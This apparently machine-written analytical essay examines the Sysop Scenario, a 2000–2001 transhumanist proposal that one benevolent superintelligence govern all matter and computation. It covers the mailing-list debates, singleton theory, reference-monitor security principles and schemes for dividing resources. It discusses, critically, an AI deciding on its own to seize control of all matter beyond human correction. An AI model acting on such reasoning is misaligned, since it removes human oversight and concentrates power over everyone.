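# Should a single benevolent superintelligence control access to computing resources?

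## The proposal and its history

The Sysop Scenario is a proposal that transhumanists debated in 2000 and 2001. A single benevolent artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human, would act as the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. It would grant people's requests unless they violated someone else's rights. The name is short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who in 2000 became a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit devoted to building such minds safely.

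Whoever controls the computer a mind runs on can slow the mind down, copy it, alter it or switch it off. If people one day live as such minds, and if nearly any matter can be made into a computer, then controlling matter means controlling people. Someone will have that control, and the question is whether one trustworthy AI should have the final say over how it is used.

Yudkowsky (2001) gives the fullest statement of the scenario in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length document whose glossary supplies much of the vocabulary. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form, which thinks like a human but enormously faster, from a strong form, which exceeds humans roughly as humans exceed chimpanzees. An upload is a mind that runs on a computer instead of a biological brain. In the method he describes,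 microscopic robots learn to predict each neuron's outputs and then take over its work, one neuron at a time, so that the person never loses consciousness. Computronium is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows; the participants expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, to produce it in bulk. Yudkowsky uses the term Friendly AI for an AI built to be reliably benevolent and to respect individual wishes. His informal summary of its aim includes ending "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".

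Such an AI might become the Sysop, which Yudkowsky describes in his glossary as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would help those living under it with almost anything, including becoming superintelligent themselves, but it would not kill one person at another's request or upload someone against their will.

### An unlikely audience

The argument took place mainly among the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists around the Extropy Institute, which began in California in the 1980s. Their mailing list dealt with life extension, space colonies, uploading, cryptography and AI. Its regulars included several people who laid the groundwork for digital currencies, such as Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai. Giulio Prisco, who joined the list in the 1990s, recalls the "strong Libertarian stance" of the early years in an article now part of Turing Church's *The extropian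 roots of cryptoeconomics*. He also quotes the principles that Max More, the Institute's founder, wrote for the movement, which oppose authoritarian social control and favour the decentralisation of power.

Not everyone on the list was a libertarian. In the autumn of 2001 one subscriber set up a separate forum for "hardcore libertarians with extropian leanings", which suggests that the main list had other members too. More (2001), in *Re: 'exi-liberty' list created*, did not object to the forum but refused to let it use the Institute's abbreviation. Still, the setting explains much of the tone of the dispute. Yudkowsky, a member of the Institute, was recommending a single irresistible authority to people who had joined a movement opposed to such authority. He thought they should make an exception because their distrust of government was based on the record of human governments.

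### The Sysop as one kind of singleton

The Sysop fits into a broader category in political philosophy, the "singleton". Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, coined the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines this agency as able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether from inside or outside, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom was writing up remarks he had published in 2002, and Yudkowsky had already applied the word to the Sysop in 2001.

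The definition covers very different arrangements. Both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship could be singletons. Bostrom even includes a universal, self-enforcing moral code, whose followers reward one another and which holdouts find it in their interest to adopt. A government of the whole Earth, however, would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach, because it would then have rivals.

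One of Bostrom's examples is a friendly superintelligence that nobody could threaten or thwart, and the Sysop is a special case of it. The Sysop would control every mind's access to the matter it runs on. A world republic, by contrast, could levy taxes, keep the peace and draw boundaries without inspecting any computation, and its citizens would own their computers much as they do now. An argument that the world needs a supreme authority, for instance to stop arms races, would therefore need further reasons to show that this authority should also control access to computing.

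Bostrom also warns against picturing every singleton as a large bureaucracy. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions and be almost undetectable in daily life, while the agents inside it pursued separate goals. This is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Bostrom thinks life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton of some type eventually, though he adds that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

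### From plan to forecast

Yudkowsky put the idea to the Extropians in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), a message of 12 March that reopened an old argument with a subscriber who signed as D. den Otter. Den Otter distrusted AI and wanted a group of people to upload themselves simultaneously. Yudkowsky answered that a "Sysop Mind" could give him what he wanted by letting him upload and grow, and would also keep the resulting "OtterMind" from harming anyone else. He urged den Otter to support building one, and thought a self-improving AI with Sysop instructions was a realistic possibility before 2015.

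In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), sent the next day, Yudkowsky described the motives of an advanced AI as "a coinflip". He thought it might be nice or might wipe everyone out, and that no programmer could coerce it either way. His plan at this stage was still to develop a Sysop at maximum speed and deploy it at once, because he expected the alternatives to be worse. Den Otter replied that being completely at something's mercy is never a good idea. He would accept a Sysop only as a temporary measure in an acutely desperate situation.

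A day later Yudkowsky appealed to all major Extropians for a consensus. In a further message in the thread (2000), he gave a Sysop Mind at least a 30% chance of working, and gave any particular person no more than a 0.1% chance of successfully uploading without one. He thought talk of individuality and Big Brother was irrelevant when a Sysop offered three hundred times the chance of survival. He did not derive either number, and his appeal depends entirely on them. He also considered only survival, which his opponents refused to do.

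By September the plan had begun to change. Yudkowsky was still advising the future ruler in *Re: Transparency and IP* (2000), where he made a "suggestion to the Sysop" about how much computing power a new child should have. But the next day, in *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP* (2000), he told Samantha Atkins, who had found serious problems in the design, that the scenario was "a logical consequence" of an AI's friendly aims and need not appear in its instructions at all. The change was incomplete, since in the same message he claimed he could write a full set of Sysop Instructions on the spot if he had to, with some dangerous shortcuts. Atkins's objections did persuade him that he should stop and write something specifically about Friendly AI.

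While Yudkowsky was writing it, Gordon Worley made the sharpest version of the libertarian complaint. In *Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001), which opened a new thread on 15 March 2001, Worley protested that his own nanobots would build his own computronium, only for the Sysop to forbid him some use of it. He said he would rather live free at the risk of destruction than live in a cage, safe from nearly everything. Another participant, Jim Fehlinger, asked whether the Sysop might have to be programmed to shut itself down once its charges had matured. "Programmed? No, not programmed," Yudkowsky answered in his reply to Fehlinger (2001). He said a Sysop would be a Friendly superintelligence that had itself decided to take the role.

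The promised text went out for comment on 18 April 2001. By then it had grown to 740 kilobytes (Yudkowsky, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, 2001), and the interlude on "Transition Guides and Sysops" took up ten kilobytes of that. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June. Almost all of the document is about how to build an AI with good and correctable goals, and the scenario that caused most of the disagreement is a short speculation near the end.

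### Who would decide

That interlude separates two roles that the earlier messages had treated as one, the Transition Guide and the Sysop. The Transition Guide is a Friendly AI that has reached superintelligence and acquired whatever tools it needs to see what lies beyond the Singularity, the transition that begins when technology creates minds greater than human ones. Its job is to get humanity through that transition. It would have to decide whether to acquire enormous power, whether to use it, and how. Yudkowsky thought the Friendly decision was to acquire it. The Guide might then build a Sysop or grow into one, but it might also judge that no Sysop was needed and leave humanity in many independent communities, like the self-governing "polises" of uploaded minds in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*.

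In Yudkowsky's account, the programmers do not make this choice. He distinguishes an AI's supergoals, which it wants for their own sake, from its subgoals, which it wants only because of what it predicts will follow. Someone who wants a wet sponge, for example, has the subgoal of putting a dry one in water. Benevolence is a supergoal and the Sysop is a subgoal, so if the prediction behind the Sysop fails, the reason for having one disappears.

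He illustrates the principle with an imaginary planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Each came to regard its answer as a moral truth, though both started out wanting to prevent accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would need to care about lives, and it would then find out which side was safer without being told to favour either party.

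By the same logic Yudkowsky listed what could overturn his own forecast. He expected a Sysop because he feared two things in a world of independent powers: that one aggressor would eventually overrun the rest, and that some sealed-off community would torture its own members. If someone showed that neither danger existed, or that a Sysop would not help, he would have no reason left to expect one. He also named four claims that would compel a Friendly AI to leave many civilisations independent:

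- no single entity can be trusted with power;
- it is unsafe to put all one's eggs in one basket;
- it is morally unacceptable to implement any one underlying moral rule;
- the frustration of people who hate Sysops would outweigh the frustration of people trapped in the torturing communities.

Yudkowsky calls all of these factual statements, but some of them are at least partly moral. Whether concentrated power fails more often than dispersed power is at least partly a matter of fact. The claim that it is wrong to impose one moral rule on everybody is not a prediction, and no amount of intelligence would settle it by measurement. Comparing people's frustrations is partly factual, but an AI that decides by adding them up has already assumed a way to weigh people against one another. The road example works because both parties want the same thing. Worley and Yudkowsky did not, because Worley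 had said outright that he would accept a greater risk of destruction in exchange for being free. The people who choose an AI's basic values would therefore still decide part of the question.

The distinction is still useful because it separates two questions. The first is whether a Sysop would be better than the alternatives, given some set of facts. The second is whether people may build an AI that is free to reach that conclusion and act on it. Someone who launches a Friendly AI expecting it to become a Sysop has not ordered that outcome, but has knowingly made it possible that everyone else will live under one.

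### "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked"

The dispute resumed in August 2001 and peaked in December. Robert Bradbury, a fellow Extropian, had contrasted a future in which everyone evolves as fast as they choose with one in which progress depends on the favours of "overlord(s)". On 6 December Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, replied partly in capitals that the Sysop Scenario had nothing to do with the Singularity, his Institute or Friendly AI. He wrote "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked" and described it as one possible outcome, given certain starting assumptions.

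He said he withdrew the scenario because he could not get the idea across. A substantial minority of readers, including "Extropian Elders", kept picturing a tribal chief who hands out favours, no matter what he said about minds that lack a chief's motives. He conceded none of the objections, and in the same message he continued to defend the scenario against Bradbury's description.

Six minutes later he sent a second message under the same title (2001). At the request of the writer Damien Broderick, it forwarded a defence he had already posted to SL4, a smaller mailing list on the Singularity. There he called the scenario "a *prediction*, not a *decision*" and left it to the first Friendly superintelligence to determine whether anything like it was needed. In March 2000 he had treated building it as an urgent project. He now claimed only that, if minds beyond the human level might still make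 war on one another, at least one comprehensible solution existed, so nobody could present the problem as unsolvable.

The argument continued on SL4 the day after the scenario was abandoned. In *Re: Sysop yet again*, Jeff Bone (2001) told Brian Atkins that the goal was noble but that a "most perfect universe" might be impossible to define in a way everyone could accept.

By 2025 Yudkowsky had given up the hope that the whole scenario depended on, and that year he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes an online debate between him and three other veterans of the Extropians list. According to this account, he now regards Friendly AI as a failed project and wants a global treaty against superintelligence, with the United States and China prepared to bomb data centres in countries that defy it.

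## How one system would govern all computing

The comparison with an operating system is fairly literal. On a shared computer running Unix, a program can read or write a file only by sending a request to the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system. The kernel checks whether the user who started the program may open the file, then either carries out the request or returns an error. Programmers call the set of available requests an application programming interface (API). The owner of a file decides what goes into it but can reach it only through the kernel.

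The Sysop would stand between people and matter in the same way. Worley quotes the message that provoked his complaint, in which Yudkowsky told people that they would own and control their computronium, but through the Sysop API, and that "trying to violate citizenship rights will result in an API error". In this debate, a citizen is any being whose rights the controller protects, whatever it is made of.

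### A house, then a laser

Suppose a woman owns some of this matter and tells it to become a house. Her request goes through the API, the Sysop finds that the house would harm nobody, and the matter rearranges itself. She doesn't have to apply for a permit. Yudkowsky thought the API could become transparent for people who dislike even the appearance of interference, so that they might never notice the check.

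Next she tells the same matter to become a laser aimed at her neighbour's house. In this example, which is Yudkowsky's own, the system returns an "illegal operation" error. The laser does not form, nobody arrests or punishes her, and she can go back to building houses. Yudkowsky admitted that the picture was crude and sounded like a child's fantasy. He offered it to show that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome.

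The example leaves unclear when the Sysop would refuse. In the footnote about the laser, the error appears when the owner tries to make the aimed weapon. In a message of March 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that the control stays hidden until "you try to zap someone without their consent", which means the refusal comes at the moment of firing. Refusing later gives people more freedom, since they may keep a laser pointed anywhere they like, but leaves less room for error. Consent also matters, because firing the same beam at the same house would be a favour if the neighbour had asked for the old house to be cleared away. The Sysop therefore could not decide from a physical description of the laser alone, and would have to know whose house it is, who is inside and what they have agreed to.

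### How control spreads

Anyone who obtained matter that the API did not control could ignore the API. Justin Corwin, another subscriber, asked why he could not run away from the Sysop's territory. Yudkowsky replied that all matter in the Solar System would be "SysopMatter", including Corwin's starship and probably Corwin himself. Anything he built at Alpha Centauri would also be SysopMatter, because he would build it with SysopMatter tools, which produce more SysopMatter.

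The reasoning has the form of a mathematical induction. If the Sysop controls every existing tool, and those tools can make only tools that it also controls, then no uncontrolled tool will ever appear. The first condition requires the Sysop to arrive before its rivals. Yudkowsky imagined the Transition Guide developing nanotechnology by the quickest route, after which the Sysop would sweep the Earth with nanobots or something even smaller. People would choose between uploading, with a share of the Solar System, and staying as they were only after this control was in place.

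The March message makes an exception for unmodified biology, which Yudkowsky supposed could "probably be safely Sysop-free". But biological people could still smelt ore and, given enough generations, build a computer. *Creating Friendly AI* closes this gap by having the Sysop keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth, even if the planet became a refuge for people who rejected advanced technology, so that nobody there could make an AI capable of suffering on a home computer. The system might still exclude people's bodies, while covering whatever they build.

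Distance also shapes the design. In *Traversable Wormholes*, an article in the Extropian magazine *Extropy*, Price estimated that uploaded people would think about a million times faster than people do now. He concluded that a single culture could hardly extend beyond a couple of light minutes. Light takes a little over eight minutes to travel between the Earth and the Sun, so an upload near the Earth that sent a request to a mind near the Sun would experience a wait of more than thirty years for the answer. The Sysop would therefore have to run its checks in or near the matter concerned, rather than from one central location, and "one system" would mean a vast number of local copies that apply the same rules. A copy at Alpha Centauri would have to operate for what its citizens experienced as millions of years without advice from the solar system.

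Yudkowsky allowed that communities might run virtual operating systems, or "Sysop skins", on top of the underlying one, much as one computer can now run several simulated computers with different software. A skin could give its members extra rules and customs, but it could not cancel the basic protection. If somebody designed a skin that let its owner create and abuse another mind, the underlying system would intervene. Yudkowsky doubted that the future would look like this, because it did not seem strange enough to be real. He also did not explain how a skin would enforce its extra rules on members who changed their minds, since doing so might count as coercion.

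### Four different powers

"Control of access" covers at least four separate powers. A controller might allocate resources by deciding who gets which matter, require approval before any program runs, or inspect running programs. It might also leave computation alone and only block physical effects on other people.

These powers can be separated, as designers of real systems have done with similar ones. Unix traditionally has an account called "root" that can override every permission. In a post to the Linux kernel mailing list, Martin quoted a claim that Linux divides root's privileges into 26 capabilities, so that a program can have one without the others.

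Stopping the laser requires only the power to block physical effects. The Sysop must sense what the beam would hit and control the matter that would produce it, but it does not need to read anybody's thoughts or vet anybody's software. A controller with this power alone would be an unbreakable shield around each person and their property, and would protect them against the aggressor Yudkowsky feared.

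Perfect shields would not help the prisoners of a community that tortures its own members, because the torture would happen inside the rulers' own computers and nothing harmful would come out. Yudkowsky considered this moral problem even worse than war, and perfect shields would make it permanent.

Corwin also asked whether he would get an API error if he tried to simulate some minds of roughly human intelligence to investigate a minor point in game theory. Most of them would be hurt, and he would kill them at the end by reclaiming their matter. Yudkowsky answered that Corwin could not run the simulation in enough detail to create citizens, and would have to think about the problem more abstractly. To enforce that, the Sysop must be able to examine a computation, tell whether there is somebody in it, and stop it if there is.

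The Sysop could still let programs start without licensing each one, and interrupt the bad ones. But where creating the victim is already part of the wrong, it would have to interrupt the program before the victim exists, so it must predict what a program will do as well as watch it. Anders Sandberg, another transhumanist, objected in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* that a Sysop would have to either confine everyone to a finite space or let some undecidable risks through.

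The system could most easily do without the power to allocate computing resources. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the available matter once and tracking ownership from then on, and he thought even this might be unnecessary if computing power became plentiful enough. A public register could handle most of this. The proposal does require inspection and the power to interrupt programs, mainly to protect hidden victims. A controller meant only to prevent war could be much weaker.

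### What a working controller requires

Computer security has long had a name for a component that stands between users and everything they might use. James Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, called it a reference monitor. He set three requirements for the mechanism that implements one:

- programs must have no way around it;
- nobody may be able to tamper with it;
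- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder used the term "complete mediation" for the principle that a system must check every access to every object.

SysopMatter is an attempt at complete mediation, since matter would respond only through the API. Ordinary kernels achieve something similar with little computation because they check only at certain points, such as when a program opens a file, rather than checking the arithmetic in between. The Sysop could take the same shortcut with lasers, but not with simulated victims, who would exist entirely in the arithmetic. The amount of arithmetic would be enormous. In Yudkowsky's description, even a primitive nanocomputer of one cubic centimetre has a trillion processors that each execute a billion instructions a second.

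Fehlinger presumed that the Sysop would need to out-think any group of its clients, so that no conspiracy could subvert it. This is demanding, because the Sysop would also be helping those clients become superintelligent and would have to stay ahead of all of them combined. Most security does not depend on out-thinking attackers. A good cipher can withstand attacks by people far cleverer than the machine that computes it, because the rule is simple and the machine follows it exactly. Fehlinger's condition applies to the extent that the Sysop relies on judgement, which clever clients can try to mislead.

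The requirement of smallness is the hardest to meet. Yudkowsky begins his discussion of design by imagining perfect software that is twenty lines long and that its designers know to be reliable for reasons they can explain to non-programmers. But perfectly Friendly behaviour, he observes, depends on so many circumstances that it would seem to need more than twenty lines. His solution is an AI that nobody has to instruct for every situation. That may be the right way to get good behaviour in unforeseen cases, but an AI that rewrites itself as it grows is very far from what Anderson wanted, a mechanism simple enough for people to examine exhaustively.

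One possible solution is to split the Sysop in two. A small enforcer, built into all matter, would only block unapproved instructions, and a large mind would decide what to approve. People might well be able to verify the enforcer, but that would only tell them that the mind's decisions always took effect, not whether those decisions were right.

A superintelligence might also produce a complete proof that its own code meets a specification, which human programmers could not do. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so a small program that people had examined by hand could check it. This seems to me the best available answer, but somebody must still write the specification, and "do not violate anyone's rights" is too vague to serve as one.

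Yudkowsky could not always apply the rule himself, and a proof checker could not settle cases that the rule leaves unclear. Bradbury asked whether he could manufacture a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours, with a built-in memory of having consented to it. Yudkowsky replied, "Probably child abuse, but I'm not sure." He thought the idea looked blazingly evil but allowed that there might be a loophole, or even that it might be entirely unproblematic.

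Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles count against the design. The first is that a system should refuse by default and grant only what a rule permits, because people who are wrongly refused will complain and so reveal the mistake. The Sysop permits by default, for the sake of liberty, so its worst mistakes would be overlooking victims, who might have no way to complain. The second is to minimise any mechanism on which all users depend, and everyone would depend on the Sysop for everything. Yudkowsky could reply that these precautions guard against the errors of human programmers, and that a superintelligence would make far fewer. People would then have to rely on the superintelligence's competence instead of these checks.

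### Rules without a ruler

If the trouble comes from having a mind in the mechanism, one option is a system without one, like the proposal from Worley that Yudkowsky called the Unix Scenario. Its "root" is not a conscious process, and the underlying reality follows definite rules. Yudkowsky considered this psychologically better than the Sysop because people would be less likely to mistake it for a tribal chief. He also considered it less plausible, though he did not say why.

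On a real Unix machine, root is an account, and somebody has the password. Splitting root's privileges helps only up to a point, because anyone who is allowed to replace the kernel can do anything the kernel can. Similarly, anyone who could amend the rules of the Unix Scenario would be the real ruler. If nobody could amend them, the first version would have to be right, because its mistakes would be permanent.

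Extropians had a related idea called nanarchy. Nanotechnology Now's *Nanotechnology Glossary N* defines it as automatic law enforcement by nanomachines or robots without any human control, and credits the definition to Mark S. Miller. (A "nanarchist", as Eli Brandt defined the word in October 1991, is instead someone who gets round government control in order to use nanotechnology.) *Nanarchy* (Miller, 2001), an entry in the encyclopedia of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm, adds that the machines prevent attempts to overthrow them or change their programming "outside of allowed channels". Those channels again raise the question of the root password.

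The idea seems to have appeared in *Extropy* too. A computer-generated abstract of a collection of the magazine, listed as More's *Extropy*, describes nanarchy as a way to prevent military instability while civilisations expand rapidly. Decentralised non-human agents would enforce a ban on aggression. The abstract also describes "empire-time", a term from Price's wormhole article in issue 11, so the passage on nanarchy may come from there. If it does, Extropians had treated automatic enforcement as a respectable subject for some years before the quarrel over the Sysop.

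Nick Szabo's essay *Proplets* describes a milder, decentralized form of control. Proplets are devices attached to property. Their manufacturers program them to respect registries of ownership and to keep their sensors and effectors within whatever law of damages the parties have agreed on. The rules come from contracts between registries, not from a central mind. Szabo thought such devices could help even with weapons of mass destruction. But no registry would control a weapon built without a proplet, so the scheme lacks complete mediation unless every manufacturer takes part, voluntarily or under compulsion.

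All these versions must choose between a rule that simple machines can follow and a rule against hurting someone without their consent. A simple rule, such as "no beam above this power may strike another person's property", is easy to verify, but it forbids demolition that the owner has agreed to and does not prevent torture inside a computer. The consent rule covers both cases correctly, but whatever applies it has to recognise persons, injuries and genuine agreement, which is most of what the Sysop needed a mind for. Such a mechanism will be large, even if it is not conscious.

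### Motives as solid as physics

Yudkowsky argued that the choice between these versions hardly mattered. In the SL4 message that he forwarded to the Extropians in December 2001, he imagined a world where nobody can hurt another person without their consent. The reason might be that a Sysop predicts the violation, that the low-level rules of a Unix reality do not allow it, or that the first Friendly superintelligence quietly adjusted the laws of physics, an idea from Michael Anissimov's "ontotechnology" scenarios. He asked what difference the reason made, except to human psychology. He claimed that people fear minds because the only ones they have met are human, and that a superintelligence's motives could be "just as solid and impartial as physical law".

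Yudkowsky had made a blunter version of the argument in March 2000, when he told an opponent that nobody personally controls their own quarks or neurons anyway. He thought that we are all at the mercy of things we did not choose, and that the sensible course was to use whichever tool was most likely to work.

If the Sysop had no wish to boss anyone around, and could not acquire one, a person going about an ordinary day would be as safe from it as from gravity. But the comparison fails in Yudkowsky's own example. He wrote that the Sysop would have no concern with people's sexual habits, so that their midnight meetings "might as well be outside the light cone of the solar system", meaning too far away for any signal to pass. If they really were that far away, the Sysop could not help someone whose partner turned violent. Unlike gravity, it has to make sure that everyone involved consents before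 it can ignore what they do.

Physical law is also more predictable than the Sysop would be. An engineer can work out beforehand whether a bridge will stand, but neither Bradbury nor Yudkowsky could work out whether the Sysop would grant Bradbury's request. Even a perfectly impartial judge's verdicts can be hard to predict, especially in new kinds of cases, which uploaded minds would produce constantly.

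People would also have different grounds for trusting physical laws and the Sysop's motives. Physical laws have held through an immense number of observations. People would know the Sysop's motives only from its design and its conduct so far, and unlike a physical law, it could behave well in order to gain their trust. Yudkowsky said that such motives *can* be as solid as physics, but his comparison does not address whether anyone could establish that a particular machine had them.

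Even a successful comparison would not have persuaded everyone on the list. A glossary that More (2001) compiled that December includes "arch-anarchy", a 1990 term for the view that people should seek to void all limits on their freedom, including the laws of nature.

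## Citizenship, shares of resources and who counts

A system that stops people from violating one another's rights needs an account of what those rights are and who holds them. *Creating Friendly AI* provides one in a few paragraphs and a long footnote. Once the Sysop controlled the Earth, it would let every living person choose whether to upload and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System (about six billion people were alive in 2001), stay on "Old Earth", or stay for a while and think about it. Money would make no difference, because a superintelligence with nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky puts it, "doesn't care how many green pieces of paper you own". According to his glossary, the Sysop would refuse any request to use more than one's share.

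The eight planets together have a mass of about 2.67 × 10²⁷ kilograms, nearly three quarters of it in Jupiter. One six-billionth of that is about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ kilograms, the mass of a ball of rock nearly 70 kilometres across. Dividing by today's population of more than eight billion would make each share about a quarter smaller. Yudkowsky doesn't say whether he counts the Sun as part of the Solar System. It has about 750 times the mass of all the planets.

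His glossary also allows a rough estimate of what a share could do. It lists a human brain at about 10¹⁷ operations a second, one ten-thousandth of what his primitive nanocomputer could do with a kilogram of matter. Each kilogram needs 100 kilowatts, so the Sun's entire output could power only about one part in 700,000 of the planets' mass if it were all made into nanocomputers, and energy would limit computing long before matter did. Each person's share of the sunlight would still power the equivalent of about six quadrillion brains.

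### People who stay behind

Yudkowsky uses the word "pedestrian" for a person who chooses to remain within human limits and twentieth-century technology when other choices are available. He borrowed the term from someone who asked to be called Debbie the Roboteer. Pedestrians on a road are slower and less sheltered than drivers, but drivers may not run them over. People who declined enhancement would likewise keep their rights.

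He thought it would be fair to leave them the Earth if the fraction of humanity that stayed was at least as large as the Earth's fraction of the Solar System's mass. The Earth has about 0.22% of the planets' mass, so at least 13 million people would have to stay. If the Sun is counted too, 18,000 would be enough. The test is easy to pass, but if a billion pedestrians stayed, each one's share of the Earth would be about one seventy-fifth of an upload's share of the planets.

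It is unclear whether pedestrians would own anything beyond the Earth. The main text ties the share to uploading, while the footnote divides the available mass among all the humans alive at the time. The difference matters most to their descendants. A woman born on Earth a century later who wanted to upload could inherit her parents' shares if they had kept them, but if they had given them up by staying, she would depend on somebody's generosity because of a choice she had no part in.

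### The copying problem

An uploaded mind can copy itself as easily as a computer copies a file, so a promise of equal shares for everyone who ever exists soon becomes worthless. Yudkowsky traces the problem to *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology. He writes that if the Sysop redivided the Solar System for each new mind, humanity might clone itself into "abject poverty" within three subjective seconds.

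Drexler had already worked through the options in notes that Hal Finney quoted to the Extropians in *Re: Land rights* (2001). If objects belonged to whoever used them first, one person could release self-copying machines and claim everything they reached. If people kept redistributing space equally, the fastest breeders would reduce everyone to the lowest standard of living at which any group still reproduced. Even if 99% of humanity limited its births, the other 1% would expand until it had absorbed almost everything.

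Drexler therefore proposed dividing space equally, but only once, and letting people provide for their descendants from their own shares. He suggested 12 April 2011 as "Inheritance Day". If somebody found a way to multiply human reproduction tenfold before then, the date would immediately move back to the previous April to exclude the sudden crowd of new claimants. Finney doubted that distant owners could enforce their claims against settlers who had fortified an asteroid. A Sysop present in all matter could enforce those claims, but everyone's property would then depend on the Sysop.

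Yudkowsky's remedy has the same core, but he would also forbid anyone to create a citizen without transferring to it at least one "Minimum Living Space", whereas Drexler left it to parents to provide for their offspring. In a March 2001 message, Yudkowsky described this space as enough matter to run as a superintelligence at full speed, without filling one's storage, until the universe collapsed or new territory became available. He guessed that the Solar System held "billions if not quadrillions" of these allotments for each living person.

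Suppose everyone starts with a trillion (10¹²) allotments, a figure in between. One woman copies herself, each copy does the same, and every pair splits its holdings equally. The other six billion people never copy themselves.

| Doublings | Everyone's holding under constant redivision | Each copy's holding under a fixed division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 20 | just under 1 trillion | 950,000 |
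| 33 | 411 billion | 116 |
| 39 | 11 billion | 1.8 |
| 72 | 1.3 | (copying has stopped) |

Under the fixed division, 39 doublings produce about 550 billion copies with 1.8 allotments each, so none of them can give away a whole allotment and still keep one. By pooling their remainders they could increase their number to a trillion, just short of a fortieth doubling. The rule would then prevent further copying, and their neighbours would still have a trillion allotments each. Under constant redivision the copying would continue, and after 72 doublings, or three days at one doubling an hour, one enthusiast's copying would have reduced everyone's share to near the minimum.

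The size of the first holding makes surprisingly little difference. A billion allotments would allow about 30 doublings and a quadrillion about 50.

Unless a superintelligence discovers new physics, computing power cannot stay plentiful enough to make the rule unnecessary, although Yudkowsky thought it might. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and demand that keeps doubling at a steady rate would eventually outgrow it.

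### Latecomers

The fixed division protects people from other people's copying, but it favours whoever was there first. Yudkowsky suggested that a Minimum Living Space might become the unit of currency, worth about as much as a dollar today. On that scale, a new citizen might start life with a dollar, while every member of the first generation would be a trillionaire.

A citizen with one allotment could not have children. Yudkowsky thought that creating a being with the urge to reproduce and giving it only one allotment would probably count as child abuse. He suggested that such a being might need a thousand allotments, or perhaps a thousandth of its creator's resources. Copies of ordinary people would often have that urge. If each copy needed a thousand allotments, the woman's copies would have to stop multiplying about ten doublings sooner. If each creator instead gave the minimum of a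 thousandth, the children of someone with a trillion allotments would have a billion each, the grandchildren a million and the great-grandchildren a thousand. The next generation would have one each and could not have children.

One defence of the arrangement is that latecomers have no grounds for complaint, because they would not otherwise exist. But the same argument would excuse creating a mind with only an hour's worth of computing power, which Yudkowsky's minimum is meant to prevent. If creators owe their creations more than existence, they may also owe them more than one allotment.

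A better defence of the inequality is that it would not hurt anyone, because even the poorest citizen would be a superintelligence with all it needed. But one allotment would then also be enough for each of the original six billion, so this defence does not explain why they should own everything else.

Yudkowsky relies on a more basic idea of fairness to justify the equal first division. If one child wants all of a candy bar and another wants half, it would not be fair to split the difference and give the first child three quarters. He argues that if 95% of humanity recognises equal division as fair, it doesn't matter that a few people would each like the whole Solar System. The example is persuasive when everyone is present, but it gives no guidance about a third child who arrives after the other two have divided the bar. Even if equal division is a just way to acquire unowned planets, it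 does not follow that the first owners may keep them for ever.

Yudkowsky does not say who could revise the division, and a vote among all citizens would bring the copying problem back. After 33 doublings, the woman's copies would outnumber the rest of the original population. Each copy would have only 116 allotments, so the copies would have a strong reason to vote for redistribution. The Sysop could deny votes to later minds, but those minds would be protected without having a say in the rules.

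Giving rights to digital people raises a similar difficulty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue humans for harm. It does not recommend giving them as many rights as possible, because some rights could give them more legitimate power and so make a takeover easier.

Territory outside the Solar System is another reason shares might need to be revised. Yudkowsky suggested that an allotment might only need to last until mining probes returned from Alpha Centauri. Its holder would then need part of what they brought back, and he did not say who would own that material.

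### What makes a citizen

The allotment rule gives the owner of a computer a strong incentive to deny that anyone lives in it, because programs that aren't citizens don't have to be given any matter and can't refuse orders.

Yudkowsky gave creators no authority over the minds they made. Bradbury asked whether someone could run altered copies of himself, see which alterations worked, and adopt them. Yudkowsky replied that the copies would be citizens and that nobody could read their minds without permission. He said that anyone who wanted the results should decide before making the copies to share them, and keep to that decision if he turned out to be the copy. He also ruled out a lower class of minds with fewer rights, writing that "You cannot create a mind so weak that you can boss it around".

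This makes the line between citizens and everything else very important, and Yudkowsky drew it in more than one place. He told Bradbury that anyone who wanted to create consciousness must create a full citizen, though his glossary says of qualia, the felt qualities of conscious experience, "I don't understand them and neither do you." The glossary's entry on life instead mentions designed minds "smart enough to count as people". A month after the exchange with Bradbury, Yudkowsky told Samantha Atkins that programmers shouldn't rewire an advanced Friendly AI without its permission even if it isn't a citizen, so at least one important protection would also cover non-citizens. Consciousness, intelligence and a will of one's own go together in a healthy human adult, but they might not in a machine.

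Corwin's proposed experiment, in which he would hurt and then delete simulated minds of roughly human intelligence, shows why it matters who counts. Yudkowsky asked whether Corwin would like to discover that he was a model in somebody's imagination and therefore had no rights. This appeal works only if the simulation contains somebody whose place Corwin could imagine taking. Yudkowsky assumed that a detailed enough simulation would contain such a person, and that a coarser one would not but would still be enough to answer Corwin's question.

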